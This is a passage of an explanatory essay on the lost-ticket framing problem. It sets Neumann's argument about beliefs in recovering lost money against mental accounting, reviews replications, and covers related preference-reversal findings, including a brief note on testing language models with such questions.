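# Separating risk attitudes from beliefs about recoverability in AI decision tests

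## The lost-ticket problem and the ideas needed to discuss it

The lost-ticket problem is a pair of hypothetical questions about a theatregoer who loses either a $10 bill or an already purchased $10 ticket on the way to a play. People answer the two questions very differently, although in both cases the theatregoer is $10 worse off and has no ticket. The usual explanation is that the difference is a mistake caused by how the loss is described. Another is that some people think a lost bill may turn up. Researchers cannot tell from the answers alone which explanation is right, and they face the same difficulty when they put questions of this kind to an AI system and want to know why its answers change.

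### The 1981 experiment

The lost-ticket problem comes from Problems 8 and 9 in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Amos Tversky, a psychologist at Stanford University, and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, had students at both universities fill in brief questionnaires in class. The students did not lose or pay any real money in either problem.

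In the cash version, 183 students imagined that they had decided to see a play with a $10 admission price and, on entering the theatre, discovered that they had lost a $10 bill. Of these students, 88% said that they would still pay $10 for a ticket. In the ticket version, 200 other students imagined that they had already paid the $10 and discovered at the theatre that they had lost the ticket. The text added: "The seat was not marked and the ticket cannot be recovered." Only 46% said that they would pay $10 for another ticket.

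The two versions can be treated as one problem because they offer the same outcomes. In both, someone who buys a ticket sees the play and ends the evening $20 poorer than at the start, while someone who goes home misses the play and ends it $10 poorer. A switcher (someone who would buy in the cash version but not in the ticket version) therefore accepts a bargain in one case and turns down the same bargain in the other. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this pattern to what researchers now call mental accounting, the sorting of money into separate categories so that a loss in one does not affect spending in another.

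However, the two versions are not worded in parallel. The ticket version contains a finality statement, which is a sentence about whether the loss is permanent. It rules out both finding the ticket and reclaiming a numbered seat. The cash version has no such statement, so the "lost" bill might have gone down a drain or might be in the other coat. If a student thought it might be in the other coat, the sum above would no longer come out the same, because buying a ticket would leave her $20 down if the bill stayed lost but only $10 down if she found it.

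This leaves room for the philosopher Michael Neumann's 2018 objection that switchers may hold different beliefs about the two losses. The objection concerns the recoverability belief, which is the probability that a decision-maker gives to getting back the lost thing or its value. Tversky and Kahneman reported no question about it, so their percentages don't show how many students believed the bill was gone for good.

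### Expected utility, and the difference between an attitude and a belief

To judge whether a belief could excuse a switch, we need an account of how beliefs and preferences combine in a choice. The standard account is expected utility theory. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the person choosing. For each option, the person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the option with the highest total.

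Kahneman and Tversky's *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984) describes a choice between $800 for sure and a gamble with an 85% chance of $1,000 and a 15% chance of nothing. The gamble pays $850 on average, yet a large majority of people take the $800. Expected utility theory can accommodate this if each additional dollar adds a little less utility than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that utility is the square root of the sum won. The sure $800 then has a utility of about 28.3, while the gamble has an expected utility of 0.85 × 31.6, or about 26.9, so the theory predicts that people will take the $800.

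A person is risk averse if they prefer a sure outcome to a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff, and risk seeking if they prefer a gamble with the same or a lower average payoff to the sure outcome. The same people can be both: when Kahneman and Tversky changed the example's gains to losses, a large majority preferred an 85% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $800. More generally, risk attitude is how a decision-maker ranks sure and uncertain outcomes once the probabilities it assigns to them are fixed.

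The last clause matters most. Suppose the person has the same square-root utility but has heard that the organiser understates the odds, and puts the chance of winning at 95%. The gamble is now worth about 30.0 to her, so she takes it, as she would at any probability above about 89%. An observer who assumes that she believed the stated 85% will wrongly conclude that she has lost her aversion to risk. The observer cannot determine both her risk attitude and her belief from a single choice.

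The difficulty also doesn't depend on whether expected utility theory describes people well. Tversky and Kahneman argued that it doesn't. In their alternative, prospect theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point and multiply those values by "decision weights" instead of probabilities. Small probabilities get more weight than their size warrants, but Tversky and Kahneman were explicit that a decision weight is not a probability. A theatregoer may sincerely put the chance of finding the bill at 2% and still weigh it as though it were larger. On the definitions used here, her belief is 2% and the extra weight belongs to her risk attitude.

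### Invariance and framing effects

The charge of irrationality rests on invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a decision problem should lead to the same choice. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) gives the fullest statement of this principle. It identifies four substantive assumptions behind expected utility theory and ranks them by how hard they are to reject. The weakest is cancellation, the rule that one should ignore any state of the world in which all the options yield the same result, and many theorists have given it up. Transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C) is open to question. Dominance, the rule that one should take an option that is better in one respect and no worse in any other, seems essential. Invariance does too, and Tversky and Kahneman consider it so basic that theorists usually assume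 it without stating it.

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently only because the options are described differently. The best-known candidate is another problem from 1981, about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. When students chose between saving 200 people for sure and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% took the sure option. When other students chose between 400 people dying for sure and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, 22% took the sure option. Saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, so the two versions offer the same options. Both versions state every outcome and probability, which leaves respondents much less room to add their own beliefs than the lost-bill problem does.

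In the 1986 paper, two descriptions are equivalent if the decision-maker, on reflection, would regard them as descriptions of the same problem. Equivalence therefore depends partly on the person choosing, and researchers can ask that person about it. Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, did so with 31 psychology students. They first answered nine pairs of problems on a computer, with the two members of each pair kept apart. They then saw both members side by side and said whether one should treat the two situations in the same way. On the disease problem, 65% had answered the versions differently, but only 10% thought the versions should be treated differently. Frisch called this a true framing effect.

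In a problem about tennis elbow, by contrast, 77% of the students expected to play through the pain more often if they had paid for a club membership, and 80% thought the payment should make a difference. Economists would call that an error, but the answers are consistent with the students' own standards, and Frisch called it a pseudo framing effect. The sample was small, and the nine pairs did not include the lost-ticket problem. Her distinction still applies to that problem, because a person who thinks the lost bill may turn up has a reason to say the two versions differ.

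Kahneman and Tversky were less sure of the ticket problem than later retellings suggest. In 1981 they wrote that preference reversals are not "necessarily irrational". In 1984 they granted that the two ticket versions, unlike the two disease versions, could be said to "differ also in substance", since paying twice for the same ticket may be more annoying than losing $10 in cash. They wrote that if such feelings are legitimate reasons, the answers do not violate invariance. The differences they had in mind were all emotional, such as regret and frustration. A difference in belief about whether the money is gone would also be a difference in substance, and a less debatable one, because it concerns how much money the person expects to have.

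### Two things called preference reversal

A preference reversal is a change in which option someone prefers between two problems, or two ways of asking, that are considered equivalent. The term covers two rather different findings. In the 1981 paper, it mostly refers to a switch that occurs when the description of the problem changes but the respondent's task, picking an option, stays the same.

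Economists often use the phrase more narrowly. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, define the phenomenon as a systematic disparity between people's valuations and their choices. For example, a person choosing between two gambles picks the first, but then puts a higher money value on the second. The task changes while the description of the gambles stays the same. According to Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, the pattern seems to imply either intransitive preferences or a breach of "procedure invariance", the principle that people's preferences should not depend on how they are asked about them.

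The lost-ticket problem is a switch between descriptions, because both versions ask for a yes or a no. If an experimenter asked for a decision in the cash version and a maximum price in the ticket version, both the task and the loss would differ, and the experimenter could not tell which difference had affected the answers.

### What a gap between two groups can show

The 1981 experiment had a between-subjects design, in which each of the 383 students answered only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The experiment showed that one group bought more often than the other.

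That does imply something about individuals, if we assume the two groups were alike. If 88% of a population would buy in the cash version and 46% in the ticket version, at least 42% must be switchers. The figure could be as high as 54%, if another 12% would switch in the opposite direction. But we can't tell from the percentages who the switchers are or what any of them believed about the bill.

In a within-subjects design, each person answers both versions, so individual switches are visible. In an example from the 1984 address, Kahneman and Tversky asked 132 undergraduates whether they would accept a gamble with a 10% chance to win $95 and a 90% chance to lose $5, and also whether they would pay $5 for a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $100. The two offers are equivalent, but 55 students answered them differently. Of those, 42 refused the gamble and bought the ticket, and 13 did the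 reverse. Comparing only the totals would have shown a gap of 22 percentage points, although 42% of the students changed their answer. Some of those changes, in both directions, may have been indecision.

The weakness of the design is that the first question can affect the answer to the second. Kahneman and Tversky saw this when they gave both ticket versions to the same people. Respondents were significantly more willing to replace a lost ticket after answering the cash version, but answering the ticket version first did not affect their cash answers. Kahneman and Tversky thought the comparison helped people see a lost ticket as lost cash.

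More recent experiments have used both designs. Miccoli and Reips (2025), in *Exact Versus Conceptual Replication*, recruited 410 people online, kept the $10 price and showed each person one version. After losing the bill, 80% would buy a ticket, compared with 65% after losing the ticket. This gap of 15 points was smaller than the original 42, and they suspected the reason was inflation, which has made $10 an implausible price for a theatre seat. In a second experiment, they raised the ticket price and the loss to €40 and had 270 people answer both versions, with the order varied. This time, 69% would buy after losing the money and 36% after losing the ticket. A third experiment, with the new price and one version per person, also produced a larger effect than the first. The gap still appears after four decades and in a different currency, though its size depends heavily on the details of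 the experiment. These results don't show whether participants thought the missing money might come back.

A tester can give a language model the cash version in one conversation and the ticket version in another, with no memory passing between them, and can repeat each as often as needed. The same decision-maker then answers both questions without the carry-over that troubles human studies. Suppose the model reliably buys after losing the bill and refuses after losing the ticket. It may have given the bill some chance of turning up, in which case its risk attitude will also have affected how much that chance was worth. Or it may have taken both losses as final and responded to the words "another ticket". The tester can't tell which from the difference in answers alone.

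## Why people switch: separate accounts, or a belief that the money will turn up

### A $10 play or a $20 play

Kahneman and Tversky explained the switch by how people keep track of costs. They proposed that people see a trip to the theatre as a transaction in which the ticket price buys the experience of the play. Someone who has bought a ticket has already charged $10 to that transaction. A second ticket raises the charge to $20, which many people find too much for one play. Someone who has lost a $10 bill has charged nothing to the play, so the ticket still costs her $10, and the missing bill only makes her feel slightly poorer.

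Their 1984 paper described three kinds of account. A minimal account includes only the differences between the current options, paying $10 to see the play or keeping the $10 and missing it. A comprehensive account also includes everything else the person owns and expects. A topical account includes whatever belongs to the topic of the decision, in this case the evening at the theatre. The minimal account is the same after either loss, and so is the comprehensive one if the two losses are equally permanent. The cost of the play differs only in a topical account, where it is $10 in the cash version and $20 in the ticket version.

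Suppose a woman has lost her $10 ticket to a play that is worth $15 to her. She counts the cost of both tickets, compares $20 with $15, and goes home. But the first $10 is gone either way, so she has turned down something worth $15 to her at a price of $10. Counting both tickets explains her refusal, though it doesn't make it rational unless paying twice would itself spoil her evening, a possibility Kahneman and Tversky allowed for in 1984.

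In their own follow-up, people who answered the cash version first were more willing to replace a lost ticket, which gives the separate-accounts explanation some support. The cash version contains no information about the ticket, and the ticket version rules out recovery whichever comes first, so it is hard to see how the order could have changed anyone's belief about getting the ticket back. It could have changed how they classified the loss. However, some respondents may have chosen to replace the ticket simply to look consistent with their first answer.

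Li and Feldman, in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, asked 502 people whether they would go to a game in bad weather. If they had paid $40 for the tickets, 32% would go, compared with 14% if friends had given them the tickets. A belief about recovery can't explain the difference, because the $40 is spent whether they go or stay at home. People seem to keep the payment on the game's account until they have watched the game, although some respondents may also have assumed that a person who pays $40 is keener on the game. The same habit would send some people out into bad weather and keep others out of the theatre, which is consistent because going to the game costs nothing extra, while going to the play costs another $10.

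Mental accounting may not be a single habit. Li and Feldman expected that people who showed it in one problem would tend to show it in others, but they found mostly weak correlations among the eight answers they compared. The highest, 0.55, was between two problems about accepting a gamble more readily when it is part of a large package. They could not include the ticket problem because each person had answered only one version of it.

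### Joan, who expects to find the bill

Neumann (2018), in *Testing Rationality*, asks when two decisions are the same. He argues that participants in these experiments are not decision theorists and may find sources of utility that the researchers did not suspect, which would change payoffs the researchers meant to hold constant. He thinks the lost bill in the ticket problem may be such a source.

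The argument starts from the fact that lost things sometimes turn up. A $10 bill found next week is still worth $10, but a ticket found next week is worth nothing because the show is over. The two losses therefore differ even for someone who thinks she is equally likely to find either object. The finality statement in the ticket version increases the difference by also ruling out finding the ticket in time.

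Neumann then imagines a woman named Joan, who is an optimist and has less money than most. She follows the same rule in both versions. In the problem's figures, it might be that she will see the play if she ends up about $10 poorer, but not if she ends up $20 poorer. When she has lost the bill, she expects to find it, so she expects that buying a ticket will leave her only $10 poorer, and she buys one. When she has lost the ticket, she knows that buying another will leave her $20 poorer, so she goes home. Her answers differ because her beliefs about how much she will lose differ.

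Neumann's explanation covers only people who, like Joan, are both short of money and optimistic about finding the lost bill. If Joan were just as hard up but believed the bill was gone for good, both versions would leave her $20 down, and she would refuse to buy in both. If she were comfortably off, she would buy in both, whatever she believed about the bill.

The rule also has to be about what Joan can afford. Seeing the play has no effect on whether the bill turns up, so her belief can affect her decision only by changing how much money she thinks she has. If being $20 down would leave her without the bus fare, that is a good reason to hesitate. But if her rule were "no play is worth $20 to me", she could apply it in the cash version only by counting the missing bill as part of the price of the play, which would also be a kind of mental accounting, and a stranger one than Kahneman and Tversky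 had in mind.

If Joan follows a rule about what she can afford, her switch is rational given her beliefs, and an experimenter who calls her inconsistent is wrong. Her beliefs may still be unreasonable. If she expects to get the bill back only because she hopes to, she has misjudged the odds, which is a different mistake from being misled by how the choice is described.

If Joan's reasoning were the whole explanation, it would have to apply to at least 42% of the students in 1981, since at least that many must have switched. It is easy to believe that many students had tight budgets, but harder to believe that so many also expected to find the bill. For most people, $10 either way also makes little difference to what they can afford. Neumann offers no data on either point, and he concedes that framing may still be real. His argument is best read as a claim that the ticket problem does not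 rule out a rational explanation, and that claim seems right.

### A budget kept on purpose

Neumann's second reading doesn't depend on optimism. A person may set aside a fixed sum for entertainment. Her first ticket uses up that sum, so buying a second would break the budget. A lost $10 bill comes out of her general funds, so the entertainment budget is unchanged. She is therefore sticking to her plan both when she buys a ticket after losing the cash and when she goes home after losing the ticket.

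Her ledger looks almost the same as the one Kahneman and Tversky described, except that she has chosen it and could give a reason for it. Someone who knows that she overspends may do better over a year with a firm limit than by deciding each evening on its merits, and a limit only works if she keeps to it when she would rather not. On reflection, she would say that the two versions differ, so by the standard in Kahneman and Tversky's 1986 paper they are not the same problem for her.

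This defence doesn't make clear why the lost ticket should count against her entertainment budget when the lost bill doesn't, since she got no entertainment from the ticket. She could just as well write off both as bad luck. If she had decided beforehand that money spent on tickets counts, whatever happens to the tickets, then her switch follows from a policy and can be rational. If she counts the loss as entertainment only because the question mentions a ticket, her switch is a framing effect.

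If Joan learned that her bill had gone down a drain, she would stop switching. The budgeter would keep switching, and so would contribute to the residual gap, the difference between the two versions that remains when people are told, and believe, that both losses are permanent. A residual gap alone would therefore not show that people were being irrational.

Li and Feldman's data include a partial test of whether people budget by category. They asked 506 people to imagine various expenses and to say, after each one, whether they would buy a $25 theatre ticket later in the week. Someone with an entertainment budget should be less willing to buy it after paying for a sports ticket than after spending the same amount on an inoculation. In fact, the type of expense made little difference. Among the half who imagined $50 expenses, 28% would buy the theatre ticket after the sports ticket and 30%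 after the inoculation. Among the half who imagined $20 expenses, the figures were 41% and 43%. Li and Feldman were partly repeating a 1996 experiment by Heath and Soll, which found that the category did matter but had only 66 participants, all of them business students.

This result counts against the budget reading, at least as an account of what most people do, but it is more favourable to Joan. Spending an extra $30 on an inoculation reduced the share who would buy a theatre ticket by 13 points, so spending unrelated to the theatre does affect some people's answers, as Neumann's argument requires. That effect also fits poorly with a strict version of the separate-accounts explanation, in which a medical expense should have little effect on whether someone buys a theatre ticket. However, the comparison with the lost-ticket problem is loose, because none of these people had lost anything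 and Li and Feldman asked about a ticket later in the week.

### Skinner's objection

The psychologist B. F. Skinner, the best-known advocate of behaviourism, made a related objection three decades before Neumann. Behaviourism explains what people do by their past experience of rewards and punishments, and makes little use of mental categories. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection*, quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner notes that Kahneman and Tversky attribute the switch to a difference in categorisation, and replies that "a difference in relevant contingencies of reinforcement should not be overlooked". A contingency of reinforcement is a regular connection between a situation, what a person does in it, and what follows.

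The quoted passage doesn't identify the contingencies, but some are easy to suggest. People who lose money sometimes find it again and can spend it, whereas a ticket found after the performance is worthless. Many people have probably also learned to be wary of paying twice for the same thing, since it often means they have made a mistake or been cheated. A person with this history might buy a ticket in the cash version but not in the ticket version, without having any view about the chances of finding the bill.

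This makes the switch understandable but leaves open whether it is rational. A habit formed in situations where lost money often turned up could persist in one where it can't. Skinner also retold the problem inaccurately. He described people losing "the money they had set aside" for a ticket, but in the 1981 problem they had simply lost a $10 bill. This matters because money set aside for the play is arguably already on the play's account. If so, Kahneman and Tversky's explanation implies a much smaller difference between losing that money and losing the ticket.

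### What the replications found

Four published repetitions of the ticket problem now have enough detail to compare, three by Miccoli and Reips and one by Li and Feldman. Li and Feldman's was a registered report, so reviewers approved the methods and planned analysis before data collection, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis that suits the results. The study recruited 1,007 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and covered 17 problems from the literature on mental accounting. Chambers (2025), in *Mental accounting under the microscope*, announced its acceptance and reported support for 11 problems, mixed support for three and none for three. To keep the survey short, Li and Feldman gave each person only half of the questions, so 503 people answered the ticket problem.

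| Experiment | Design | People | Loss and price | Buy after losing cash | Buy after losing ticket | Gap in points | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1981 | one version each | 383 | $10 | 88% | 46% | 42 | 0.44 |
| Miccoli and Reips, experiment 1 | one version each | 410 | $10 | 80% | 65% | 15 | 0.16 |
| Miccoli and Reips, experiment 2 | both versions | 270 | €40 | 69% | 36% | 33 | – |
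| Miccoli and Reips, experiment 3 | one version each | 365 | €40 | 58% | 33% | 25 | 0.24 |
| Li and Feldman | one version each | 503 | $10 | 90% | 77% | 13 | 0.18 |

Cramér's V measures how closely two things are associated, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Li and Feldman report their own V, and the other values in the table are calculated from the published numbers of people. In experiment 2 the same people answered twice, so its V would not be comparable with the others.

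At $10, the two recent estimates agree well. Li and Feldman put the gap at 13 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 20), and Miccoli and Reips put it at 15. The effect at this price is still there, but it is much smaller than in 1981. In Li and Feldman's experiment, the odds of buying were 2.8 times as high after losing the cash as after losing the ticket, compared with about 8.6 times as high in 1981.

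Most of the change has happened in the ticket version. Li and Feldman's cash group answered almost exactly as the students did in 1981 (90% against 88%), while the share willing to replace a lost ticket rose from 46% to 77%. Joan's optimism about the bill affects only the cash version, so people can't have narrowed the gap by becoming more pessimistic about lost bills. The falling value of $10, which Miccoli and Reips suspected, is a more plausible cause, but it fits both explanations, because a play that has cost $20 no longer seems expensive and being $20 poorer no longer hurts much.

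Miccoli and Reips chose their higher price of €40 after asking 49 people the most they would pay for a theatre seat. Most answered between €31 and €40. The €40 price more than makes up for inflation, since they calculated that $10 in 1984 was worth about $26 in 2021. The gap grew, but it didn't reach the original 42 points in either €40 experiment.

At the higher price, people also became less willing to buy after losing cash, and 42% refused in experiment 3. Some of them would probably have refused a €40 ticket even if they had lost nothing, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Kahneman and Tversky's view that a cash loss would affect the decision only slightly. In both €40 experiments, people who were prepared to pay more for theatre seats in real life were more likely to buy, whichever loss they had imagined. Separating the effect of the price from the effect of the cash loss would take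 a third version in which nothing has been lost, and none of the experiments in the table has one. They show that losing a ticket puts people off more than losing cash does, but not how much losing cash puts them off.

Of the five experiments, only experiment 2 could show whether individuals switched. Miccoli and Reips report totals for each version, not individual changes, but the totals imply that at least 88 of the 270 people switched. They ran experiment 3 partly because they worried that people who saw both versions might have exaggerated the contrast. Showing people both versions creates another problem if, as in 1981, only the ticket version rules out recovery, because they could easily notice that nothing similar applies to the cash.

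Miccoli and Reips also varied whether people imagined buying their tickets at the box office or online. In experiment 3, 43% of the box office group would buy a ticket after losing cash and 37% after losing the ticket, a gap of 6 points. In the online group, the figures were 75% and 29%, a gap of 46 points. The other two experiments showed no comparable difference, and Miccoli and Reips advise caution. They suggest that the groups may have differed in age and in how much they liked the theatre. People who imagined losing €40 in notes may instead have wondered whether they had enough cash left to pay at the box office, a problem that wouldn't arise online. If so, they were filling in a practical detail that the question had left out, much as Joan does.

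The price change added another uncertainty of this kind, because there is no €40 note and people in the cash version had to imagine losing several notes at once. Miccoli and Reips suggest that future research check this. It could matter to Neumann's argument, since people may think several missing notes are less likely to turn up than a single one.

### Nobody has told people that the cash is gone

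None of these experiments tests the belief that Neumann describes. Li and Feldman, who reprint their questions in full, kept the original wording, in which only the ticket "cannot be recovered". Miccoli and Reips also report using the original instructions, and they added questions about how much people liked the theatre, how often they went and the most they would pay for a seat. Neither team reports asking whether people expected to get the money back, and neither relates the answers to income, which would have helped to show whether the switchers were short of money.

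A variant by Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist at California State University, Fullerton, has the same asymmetry. His *Instructions for Decisions to buy a Ticket* ask people to imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they have lost their ticket, some cash, or both. The ticket price and the amount of cash vary between trials, and people rate how likely they would be to buy a ticket at the same price. Birnbaum tells them that the seat is not marked and that they cannot recover the ticket, but not whether they can recover the cash. The page gives no results.

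The design could still measure how much less a cash loss puts someone off than a ticket loss, which a yes or no can't. Suppose that losing $30 in cash lowered someone's rating as much as losing a $10 ticket did. A dollar lost in cash would then put her off only a third as much as a dollar lost on a ticket, but we wouldn't know why. She might be keeping the cash in a separate account and letting only some of the loss affect her decision. Or she might think she has a two-in-three chance of finding the money, and so count only a third of it as lost. A mixture of the two would also fit the ratings.

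The missing experiment would be easy to run. It needs a cash version in which the bill has, say, blown into a river, followed by a question about whether the respondent believed the money was gone. If Joan's reasoning explains the switch, people should be less willing to buy in that version, and this drop should close the gap. If people are keeping separate accounts or sticking to a budget, their answers should hardly change.

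## Other preference reversals and the beliefs that might explain them

Neumann treats other well-known findings as he treats the ticket problem. He looks for something the experimenters left unsaid and asks whether people who filled the gap for themselves might be consistent after all. But with enough freedom to invent beliefs, one can make almost any pair of answers consistent, so a proposed belief has to pass two tests. It must produce the reversal when someone works through the numbers, and there must be some evidence that people hold it.

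### The 400 people nobody mentions

In the disease problem, most students chose the sure programme when it was described as saving 200 of the 600 people, but few did when it was described as leaving 400 to die. The first description doesn't specify what happens to the other 400. Neumann suggests that people who are not counted as saved might still live, which isn't far-fetched, since patients recover from many diseases without help. The second description rules this out because it specifies that 400 people will die. The wording is lopsided in the same way as in the ticket problem.

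However, this belief doesn't give people a reason to switch if they apply it evenly. Suppose that half of the people who are not saved recover anyway. The sure programme then leaves 400 survivors, the 200 it saves and half of the other 400. The gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, in which case 300 recover. That also averages 400 survivors, and the averages match at any recovery rate. Optimism also makes the gamble look safer, because its worst outcome is 300 survivors instead of none. People would expect more survivors on average from the sure programme only if they were more optimistic about those it leaves out than about those the gamble fails to save.

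In *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (2015), David Mandel, a psychologist at Defence Research and Development Canada, gives a reason why they might be. He argues that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". The gamble is less open to this reading because each of its outcomes accounts for all 600 people. A person who reads the sure programme this way expects it to save between 200 and 600 people, while the gamble saves 200 on average, so she chooses the sure programme. In the other version, she reads "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". The sure programme then saves at most 200 people, so she chooses the gamble. In both versions, she chooses the option she expects to save more lives.

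The usual argument that the two versions are equivalent is that 600 minus 200 is 400. Mandel calls this "proof by arithmetic" and objects that it works only if every number is exact. Numbers in ordinary speech often aren't exact. For example, a landlord who asks for two references means at least two.

### Tests of the "at least" reading

In an experiment first published in 2014, Mandel gave participants a similar choice about 600 people at risk in a war-torn region, then asked what they thought the number in the sure option meant. Of the participants, 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The usual framing effect appeared only among those who said "at least". Those who read the number as exact chose much the same way in both versions.

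Mandel also completed the description, saying that the sure option would save 200 people and not save the other 400. The share who said "at least" fell to 24%, the share who said "exactly" rose to 59%, and the framing effect disappeared. Giving a reason for the number can have a similar result. When Mandel told people there were only 200 doses of vaccine, 71% of those who read about lives saved took 200 as a maximum. *An information processing view of framing effects* (Jou, Shanteau and Harris, 1996) had already shown that a framing effect can vanish when people understand the causes behind the numbers.

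Mandel asked people about the belief as well as the choice, which provides the kind of evidence that the ticket problem lacks. But he asked right after they had chosen, and Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, point out that some people may have picked the reading that best justified their choice. When Claus put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question in an earlier experiment, 79% said they had read the numbers as exact, and the framing effect appeared both among them and among the others.

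Another approach is to put the word "exactly" before the number, which should remove the effect if Mandel is right. In his own test, 58% took the sure option when it saved 200 people and 26% took it when 400 died, a gap of 32 points. With "exactly" added, 59% and 43% took it, a gap of 16. The smaller gap fits his explanation, but he had only about 38 people in each group, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the procedure with about 98 people in each group and still found a strong framing effect. They also reported results from a colleague who uses "exactly" in a yearly classroom exercise. Over two years and 250 students, 63% chose to save exactly 200 people and 25% chose to let exactly 400 die.

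Claus and Walch found a smaller but still significant effect among 52 German-speaking students, who answered both versions with other tasks in between. When the wording included the German word for "exactly", 52% chose the sure option in the version about saving and 35% in the version about dying.

Claus and Walch's next experiment is harder for Mandel's account to explain. They compared the German equivalents of "at most" and "up to", which set the same upper limit. If the sure option saves at most 200 people, fewer may be saved, and if at most 400 will die, fewer may die, so a reader who attends to the limits should show the framing effect in reverse. With "at most" the effect did reverse, as 42% took the sure option when it was about saving and 56% when it was about dying. With "up to", the figures were 59% and 45%, which is the usual direction. The two groups gave similar ranges when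 asked how many might be saved or die. Claus and Walch suggest that "at most 200 will be saved" draws attention to those who won't be, while "up to 200" keeps attention on the saving. This explanation doesn't require the two groups to hold different beliefs about the number of survivors.

Mandel's explanation also accounts for part of the effect in the largest recent test, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026). DeKay recruited 1,943 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,697 after exclusions. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Some people read the standard descriptions, while others read descriptions in which both options stated the good and bad parts of every outcome.

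| Descriptions | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the sure option incomplete | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
| Both options complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |

Completing the descriptions removed more than half of the gap. Most earlier studies had found that doing so removed the whole gap, but DeKay notes that those studies were usually small, with fewer than 100 people reading complete descriptions.

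We also can't attribute all of the part that disappeared to Mandel's explanation. A complete description removes the ambiguity about the other 400 people, but it also puts a bad outcome next to the good one, which could make the sure option less attractive even to someone who had read 200 as exact from the start. DeKay shows that simple versions of the two explanations predict the same choices in all his conditions. Separating them would require asking people what they believed, and Claus's result suggests that the timing of that question matters.

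Neumann's suggestion may still explain some of the remaining 9.9-point gap. DeKay's complete gain wording says that 400 people "are not saved", while the loss wording says that they die. His best explanation for the remaining gap is that "some people are not saved" sounds less negative than "no people are saved". The gap could also come from the uneven optimism that Neumann's suggestion requires, with people hoping that a few of the unsaved will survive but giving up hope when nobody is saved. Nobody has asked participants whether they read the wording this way.

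### Free chocolate

In the free-chocolate experiment, Kristina Shampanier and her colleagues offered passers-by a choice between a good chocolate truffle and an ordinary Hershey's Kiss. At 15 cents for the truffle and one cent for the Kiss, 27% of customers took the Kiss. The researchers then lowered both prices by a cent, which made the Kiss free, and 69% took it. The truffle cost 14 cents more than the Kiss both times, so a customer who only compares what she gets with what she pays should not change her mind.

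Neumann replies that paying is itself a bother. Someone who buys a one-cent Kiss has to find her purse, count out the money and wait, which she avoids by taking a free one. A truffle buyer has to do this at either set of prices. If avoiding the bother is worth five cents to her, the truffle effectively costs 14 cents more than a one-cent Kiss but 19 cents more than a free one.

This can make an individual's switch rational only if the truffle is worth between 14 and 19 cents more to her than the Kiss. Above that range she buys the truffle both times, and below it she takes the Kiss both times. This explains the whole shift only if about 42% of customers fall in that narrow range, or if the bother is worth much more than five cents.

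Shampanier told Pacific Standard, in *The Strange Effects of Free Stuff*, that she doubted people were too lazy to get a cent out of their wallets. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment at a cafeteria checkout, where customers were already paying for a meal, so buying a chocolate added almost no trouble. More customers still took the chocolate when it was free, and fewer bought the truffle. Transaction costs may have inflated the first result, but they can't be the main reason for the second.

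Beliefs about recovery play no part here, because nobody in the experiment loses anything that could be recovered. Neumann adds a missing cost, which the researchers could remove by changing the setting, without asking anybody what they believed.

### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a reversal between choices and prices. They used pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. A "$-bet", as Loomes and Pogrebna describe it, offers a fairly high prize with a probability well below one half. A "P-bet" offers a much better chance of a smaller prize. One pair from the later literature looks like this:

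| | Chance of winning | Prize | Otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | lose $1 | $3.86 |
| $-bet | 11 in 36 | $16 | lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose the P-bet over the $-bet when they can have only one. But when they own the bets and have to name the lowest price at which they would sell each, they often ask more for the $-bet. Suppose a woman chooses the P-bet but asks $5.00 for the $-bet and $3.50 for the P-bet. If those prices are exactly what the bets are worth to her, she should prefer the $-bet, because she prefers $5.00 to $3.50.

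Many economists found this hard to accept. David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", according to the abstract of their 1979 paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. One suspicion was that people answered carelessly because nothing was at stake, so Grether and Plott paid some participants a flat fee and let the others play for real money. The flat-fee participants priced the $-bet higher in 56% of the cases where they chose the P-bet. With real money at stake, the figure was 70%. Collins and James (2015) confirm that the reversal survived all of Grether and Plott's variations, though Cox and Grether made it less common in 1996.

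A belief about recovery explains little here, because the experimenter states the probabilities and payoffs, including the payoff for a loss, and settles the bet on the spot. Someone might distrust the stated odds, but she would presumably distrust them equally when choosing and when pricing. To explain the reversal, her belief would have to change between the two tasks, and nothing in the description of the bets gives her a reason to change it.

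Edi Karni and Zvi Safra offered a different explanation in 1987. They argued that the pricing procedure itself can produce the reversal, even in someone whose ranking of gambles never changes. Experimenters usually elicit prices with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. The owner of a bet names her lowest selling price, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the offered amount. Otherwise, she plays the bet.

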